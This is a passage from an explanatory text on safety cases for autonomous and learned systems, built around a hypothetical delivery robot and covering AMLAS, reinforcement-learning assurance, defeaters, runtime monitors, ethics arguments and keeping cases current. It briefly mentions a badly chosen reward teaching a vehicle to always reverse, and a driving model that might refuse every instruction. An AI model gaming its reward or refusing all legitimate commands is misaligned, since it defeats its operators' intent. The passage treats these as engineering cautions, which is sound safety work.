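| 5. Verification | Results on data the developers have not seen | Find how much fog brings the score below 0.90 |
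| 6. Deployment | Tests on the real hardware and a log of assumptions to monitor | Repeat the tests after compressing the model to fit the car's computer |

The second stage needs particular care because mean average precision combines missed signs, false signs and badly placed signs into one score. A model could reach 0.90 and still miss more signs than the first stage allows. Paterson and colleagues therefore ask engineers to show that the chosen score is high enough to satisfy all three original requirements.

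AMLAS was designed mainly for learning from labelled examples, so it suits the delivery robot's pedestrian detector, because people can label the pedestrians in images. It suits a learned constraint less well because nobody can label the true boundary of "too close". AMLAS also assumes that the machine's safety requirements are correct from the start, so a company could complete all six stages for a robot that has to stay only 0.3 m from pedestrians, even if that is too close.

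### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, rewarding good results. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to this method. The controller generates its own data as it explores, usually in a simulator, so the third stage produces plans for training, internal tests and verification instead of fixed data sets. A separate team writes the verification plan, which the developers do not see. The log from the fourth stage records the reward function because a badly chosen reward can produce unwanted behaviour. For example, a vehicle might learn to always drive in reverse, which could be dangerous for some loads.

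Imrie and colleagues tried the method on a simulated vehicle that delivers goods:

| | Requirement | Developers' 1,000 trials | Verifiers' 500 random trials | Verifiers' 250 trials starting near an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal before running out of energy | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | No more than 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | No more than 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

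The vehicle passed the random trials but missed two of its targets when it started near an obstacle. Imrie and colleagues recommend going back to the third stage to reconsider the plans. The result supports their case for independent verifiers, since the developers' own tests had found nothing wrong.

Even the passing results are weaker evidence than they appear. The second requirement limits the time spent in unsafe zones on each trip, but the test results give only an average. A vehicle that spent no time there on half its trips and 31 steps on the other half would average 15.5 steps but break the limit on half its trips. The 304 successes in 500 trials are also compatible with a true success rate of about 57%.

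The verifiers also used a model checker, but the formulas printed in the paper swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. As written, they require the vehicle to hit the obstacle on at least 60% of its trips. This is probably an error in the write-up, since the reported results fit the intended meaning. Reviewers still need to catch such errors, because a model checker would apply the formulas exactly as written.

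### Vehicles that take instructions

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and plain-language instructions and produces driving actions. A passenger could tell such a car to reverse when a child is behind it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) offers one pattern for arguing that a vehicle rejects dangerous instructions and another for arguing that it accepts suitable ones. Both are needed because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first.

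To fill in the patterns, engineers list situations such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. For each one, they work out which instructions would be dangerous and what should happen after a safe one. Yu and colleagues built a case this way for SimLingo, a driving model that runs in a simulator. The case's top claim is that SimLingo is safe enough to use, but the stated context limits this to the simulator, where pedestrians behave randomly. Their procedure includes searching the system's documents for evidence to support each claim, but has no separate step for finding evidence against it.

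Delivery robots that remote operators can steer need a similar argument. Coco's robot hit a Chicago bus shelter after an operator chose to steer through it. A safety case claiming that the robot rejects dangerous commands would have prompted someone to test whether it did.

### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt part of a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, distinguish two kinds. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence does not justify the claim, for example because the test images came from an older camera. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a video of the robot passing 0.8 m from a child. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that engineers must defeat each defeater, mitigate it, or openly accept it as a remaining doubt. If the doubt is significant and they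 can do none of these, the top claim fails.

Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to search for defeaters throughout development. One way to do this is to make each step of the argument deductive wherever possible, so that a claim must be true if the claims supporting it are. An argument that covers each hazard in turn is deductive only if the list of hazards is complete. The engineers therefore have to add completeness as a side claim and support it, and reviewers can test that claim by looking for a missing hazard.

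Another way is to ask whether the evidence can tell a true claim from a false one. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest measuring the weight of evidence e for a claim c as

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) ÷ (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)).

P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose the company claims that its robots leave enough room for wheelchair users, and offers a month without complaints as evidence. This might have a probability of 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.85 if it is false, because few wheelchair users pass the robots and fewer complain. Its weight is then (0.95 − 0.85) ÷ (0.95 + 0.85), or about 0.06. The company could instead invite 20 wheelchair users to a trial. Suppose the probability that they all say they have enough room is 0.60 if the claim is true and 0.02 if it is false. If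 they all say so, the weight is (0.60 − 0.02) ÷ (0.60 + 0.02), or about 0.94.

These probabilities are guesses, and Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer rough judgements such as "low" or "high". Comparing the probabilities still shows that the quiet month is nearly worthless as evidence.

A company can also ask a separate team to build a countercase, which argues that the machine is unsafe. That team needs only one strong defeater to succeed. The original case is finished when no credible doubt would change its conclusion and the company has examined and accepted every doubt that remains.

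Some engineers measure progress by counting defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 8|10 means a team has resolved eight of ten defeaters. But the remaining two could be trivial or fatal, and a team can improve its score by adding easy objections and answering them. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about such "confidence-inflating" defeaters. It recommends recording each defeater's severity, the assumptions behind it, and the reason for any decision to dismiss it.

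### Three roles for a learned constraint

How much a safety case depends on the learning depends on what the company uses the constraint for.

A company can treat a learned constraint as a source of requirements for its robot. Suppose a learning program infers that people leave about 1.0 m of space beside adults and 1.5 m beside toddlers. Engineers write this as a rule, and parents, wheelchair users and other people on the street review it and try it out. The engineers then test the robot against the reviewed rule. The safety case doesn't have to show that the program learned correctly, because the evidence for the rule comes from the review.

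The company can instead build the constraint into a runtime monitor, which hands control to a simple fallback when the robot approaches the learned boundary, as in the Simplex architecture. The safety case must then claim that the boundary is in the right place, because the monitor will not react to a danger that the boundary does not account for.

The third option is to penalize violations of the constraint during training, so that the controller learns to keep them low. This option is the hardest to defend if nothing else protects pedestrians, because the program can learn the wrong constraint, and the controller can fail to follow a correct one.

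| Role | Claim | Evidence | Main defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of requirements | The reviewed rule suits the people affected, and the robot follows it | Records of the review, trials with affected groups and tests against the written rule | The recordings omitted somebody's needs, and the reviewers did not notice |
| Runtime monitor | The monitor reacts in time whenever the robot is about to break the constraint | Rates of missed dangers and false alarms, and braking tests | The learned set treats a dangerous state as safe |
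| Controller training | The trained controller keeps to the constraint wherever it operates | Independent tests of difficult cases, and the reward and cost functions | The controller behaves well in training and badly in an unfamiliar situation |

The first role depends least on accurate learning, because a wrong number does no harm if the reviewers correct it. However, the reviewers might defer to a figure that looks precise, and they may not think of a rule that the program failed to propose, such as keeping off kerb ramps. The engineers should therefore also ask open questions, as in IEEE 7000.

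The other two roles become less risky when the company adds a second layer of protection. If the robot must obey both the learned monitor and a hand-written minimum distance, an error in the learned set cannot relax that minimum. If a verified monitor corrects the controller, the safety case needs no safety claim about the controller's training. The learned cost then mainly reduces the number of corrections.

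This division of labour fits the conclusions of a 2024 seminar that Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues reported in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*. The participants doubted that formal models of neural networks would become feasible, but thought engineers could rigorously model the monitors and "safety wrappers" around them.

### A fragment for the delivery robot

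Suppose the company uses the learned constraint as a runtime monitor. The fragment below shows part of its safety case, and all the failure rates are invented.

| Element | Content | Evidence | Failures per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top goal | On the pavements of one named district, the robot gives pedestrians enough room | The goals below | At most 2.1 in 10,000 |
| Context | Dry pavements at least 2 m wide, in daylight, at up to 1.5 m/s; "enough room" means 1.0 m | The operational design domain | |
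| Strategy | Argue over each way in which the robot could come too close | A hazard analysis | |
| Goal: data | The recordings cover the district's streets and the people who use them | A coverage map, and counts by type of pedestrian | No separate rate |
| Goal: learned set | The set includes every state from which this robot can no longer keep 1.0 m clear | Braking tests, and a comparison with the calculated backward reachable tube | 1 in 10,000 |
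| Goal: perception | The robot detects each pedestrian in time and locates them accurately | An AMLAS case for the detector | 1 in 10,000 |
| Goal: fallback | When the monitor reacts, the robot brakes or backs away in time | Staged encounters | 1 in 100,000 |

The limit on the top goal is the sum of the last three rates:

0.0001 + 0.0001 + 0.00001 = 0.00021, or 2.1 in 10,000.

This limit holds even if the failures are related. The sum counts an encounter twice if both the detector and the fallback fail, so it can overstate the total but not understate it. Bloomfield and Rushby use the same rule to combine doubts about claims. A fleet with 20,000 encounters a day would come too close to pedestrians at most 4.2 times a day on average.

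The data goal has no rate of its own because it supports the rate for the learned set. If the recordings came from quieter streets, the figure of 1 in 10,000 would apply only to those streets.

By the 3 ÷ n rule, the company needs 30,000 clean encounters to support the learned-set rate and another 30,000 for perception, unless the same encounters can test both. The fallback is easier to test because engineers can trigger it deliberately. If the robot needs the fallback in 1 encounter in 100, the fallback can fail in 1 activation in 1,000 and still meet its target. Showing this takes 3,000 clean activations, and the company also needs evidence that the robot needs the fallback in only 1 encounter in 100.

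The chances of being wrong about each failure rate add up, just as the rates themselves do. With 95% confidence in each of the three rates, the company can be sure of only 85% confidence in the total. To reach 95% confidence overall, it would need about 41,000 encounters for each of the first two rates and 4,100 activations of the fallback.

The argument is not deductive, because the table omits some of the ways the robot could come too close. A remote operator could override the monitor, or the monitor's software could crash. The company would have to add a goal for each and include its failure rate in the sum.

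### When the norm is wrong

Suppose the company learned its constraint from couriers, who consistently left 1.0 m. It then tests the robot with residents who use walking frames. When the robot passes at 1.1 m, they stop and hold on to a wall, because they cannot step aside quickly if it swerves. If 1 encounter in 50 involves one of these residents, and the robot passes each of them at 1.1 m, it gives people too little room in 200 of every 10,000 encounters, about 95 times the limit in the safety case.

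Yet every number in the fragment still holds. The learned set matches the couriers' norm, the robot detects the residents, and the brakes work. The error is in the context, where the company defined "enough room" as 1.0 m.

The trial is evidence against the top goal (a rebutting defeater). It also undercuts the inference from "keeps 1.0 m clear" to "gives pedestrians enough room". Reducing the three failure rates to zero would not resolve either problem. More tests against the learned set would not either, because those tests would use the couriers' norm as the standard of correctness.

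The templates for autonomous systems by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) have a place for the missing claim. Engineers must show that the requirements are well defined, complete and valid before they can conclude that a system that meets them has the property they want. The company would need to add a goal stating that 1.0 m is enough for everyone who uses these pavements, and support it with trials involving people who have different needs.

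If those trials lead to a clearance of 1.5 m, other parts of the case have to change too. When a robot and a person are each at least 0.5 m wide, a 2 m pavement leaves at most 1.0 m between them. The company would have to restrict its robots to pavements at least 2.5 m wide or have them wait somewhere out of the way. It would also have to repeat the tests of the learned set, the detector and the fallback at the new distance.

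### Ethics assurance arguments

A clearance that suits everyone doesn't settle whether the robots should be there at all. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) extends the safety case to this question. Its top claim is that using the machine for its intended purpose will be ethically acceptable, defined as no affected group being able to reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. Because someone can object to almost anything, an objection counts only if it would still be reasonable after considering other people's interests.

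The argument has separate parts for benefits, harms and limits on people's autonomy. Each produces a table showing which groups are affected and how. The tables are then compared in a part on justice, which has priority over the others. Transparency supports every part, because nobody can check the claims without information about the machine and the company's decisions.

Porter and colleagues apply the pattern to an imaginary robotaxi service. Passengers gain mobility, pedestrians might gain safety and cleaner air, and taxi drivers may lose their jobs. The justice argument requires that no group bears only risk, that the company compensates groups who bear risk for very little benefit, and that the service does not entrench existing inequalities. Porter and colleagues' working assumption is that the company should not deploy the service if it can't eliminate these problems.

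The affected groups, or representatives they trust, then meet specialists to discuss the remaining trade-offs. They compare their intuitions with ethical principles and practical facts, and adjust the plan until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise. In the robotaxi example, they might agree to the service if the council publishes air-quality data and taxi drivers receive retraining. Porter and colleagues suggest that everyone imagine not knowing which group they belong to, to stop the most powerful participants from dominating.

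The delivery robot would have trouble passing the first test. Customers get meals and restaurants get sales, but pedestrians who never order anything get only the risk and inconvenience. The company could pay to widen narrow pavements or repair kerb ramps. This might fairly compensate pedestrians for having to step aside now and then, but not for being stuck in the road.

The Glendale councillor's complaint that nobody had asked permission falls under autonomy. Porter and colleagues accept that a trusted regulator may consent on people's behalf when asking them individually is not feasible. That would answer the complaint only if such a regulator had considered the robots.

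An assessor can check who attended the meetings and whether the company kept its promises, but can't measure whether an objection is reasonable the way one can measure a braking distance. The pattern also doesn't specify how to measure harms such as stress or how much of them is tolerable. Its main advantage over an ordinary safety case is that the company has to state its value judgements as claims, so the residents with walking frames would know which claim to challenge.

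### Keeping the case up to date

A safety case describes a particular version of a machine in particular surroundings, and both change. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, warn that an outdated case gives a false sense of safety. They propose "live" cases that link each claim to current data and to the safety performance indicators that UL 4600 requires. Lagging indicators, such as crashes, near misses and traffic violations, measure harm or risk that has already occurred. Leading indicators, such as sensor faults, can give earlier warning. If an indicator contradicts a claim, the company may have to ground its fleet until it finds the cause.

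Some claims are hard to monitor. A robot cannot report its own rate of missed detections, for example, because it has no way to detect when it has missed a pedestrian. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba et al., 2026) suggests indirect measures, such as estimates of the perception model's uncertainty and conditions that affect its performance, like weather and time of day. The company could also have people review a random sample of recordings.

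*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* distinguishes between recalibrating an assumption and changing the structure of the argument. Suppose the council has set a limit of 3 failures in 10,000 encounters, and the rate for perception turns out to be 1.3 in 10,000 instead of 1. The total rises to 2.4, which is still within the limit, so the company can correct the figure and leave the argument as it is. Complaints from people with walking frames would require a change to the structure, with a new goal and new evidence. A company could abuse recalibration by raising a threshold every time its robots exceed it, so somebody independent should approve the change.

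#### Software updates and retraining

When the company updates its software, it has to identify which claims relied on the old version. Links between claims and evidence make this easier. Waymo's August 2025 release changed how its cars predicted other road users' behaviour, and a link from the prediction software to the claim about stopping for school buses would have shown that the claim needed new tests. Updates are harder to manage when another company supplies the model. Lee and colleagues point out that the supplier may change the model outside the system owner's control, so the version in use may no longer be the one the safety case covers. A delivery company could avoid this by running a fixed copy of the model on the robot.

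Engineers need to compare a retrained constraint with the old one. They should first review the states that the old constraint forbade and the new one permits, because the robot can now enter them. They should also check newly forbidden states, which might prevent the robot from moving off a kerb ramp.

Retraining on recent recordings can also make the constraint worse. Once robots are common, pedestrians may learn to step aside for them. Retraining on recordings of these encounters could lower the estimate of how much room people want, and the next version of the robot would pass closer. The company could reduce this risk by keeping its recordings from before the robots arrived and by asking people how much room they want.

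#### Changing norms

Norms can change even when the machine stays the same. Paterson and colleagues recommend regularly checking whether the safety requirements are still suitable, as well as whether the component meets them. In one case, using an AI system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer revealed a hazard that its designers had not identified. The system could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue, so the team revisited its hazard analysis.

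Sensors will not detect that a new school has opened or that residents have become less tolerant of robots. The delivery company therefore needs a complaints line that someone monitors and a fixed date for reviewing the clearance with the people affected.

### Do safety cases encourage wishful thinking?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She recommended that they try to show that it is unsafe.

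The best-known example is the RAF's Nimrod aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 concluded that a careful safety case would have found the danger and prevented the accident. The people responsible had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork.

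Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them short and easy to understand, and he proposed renaming them "risk cases" to encourage people to think about danger. As another remedy, *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* suggests beginning the argument before collecting the evidence. Engineers who start with test results tend to build the argument around them, so they may overlook claims that nobody has tested.

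Bloomfield and Rushby accept that bias is a natural concern and consider outside reviewers a good defence, but note that these reviewers usually arrive late and only occasionally. Defeaters and countercases are meant to challenge the engineers throughout. These methods answer Leveson's objection only if someone looks hard for defeaters. A team that wants to launch a robot could write ten weak defeaters and dismiss them all, while a disability organisation with a budget for a countercase would be motivated to find a strong defeater.

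Research on how people assess safety cases offers limited reassurance. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, whose work Bloomfield and Rushby cite, examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence in a safety case. They got implausible results from all 12 by slightly changing the proposals' own examples. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* reports interviews with 19 practitioners, who relied mostly on peer review, defeaters and checklists, and were wary of numerical methods. Wagner (2026), in *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, describes a method for checking arguments and evidence, and has applied it to cases from several autonomous vehicle developers. He says systematic ways of evaluating such cases remain underdeveloped.

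None of this shows that machines with highly rated safety cases hurt fewer people. That would be hard to test, because serious accidents are rare and careful companies may both write better safety cases and build better machines. A regulator could more easily test the assessors by giving them several safety cases with known faults, including one with no justification for its 1.0 m clearance, and counting how many faults they find.
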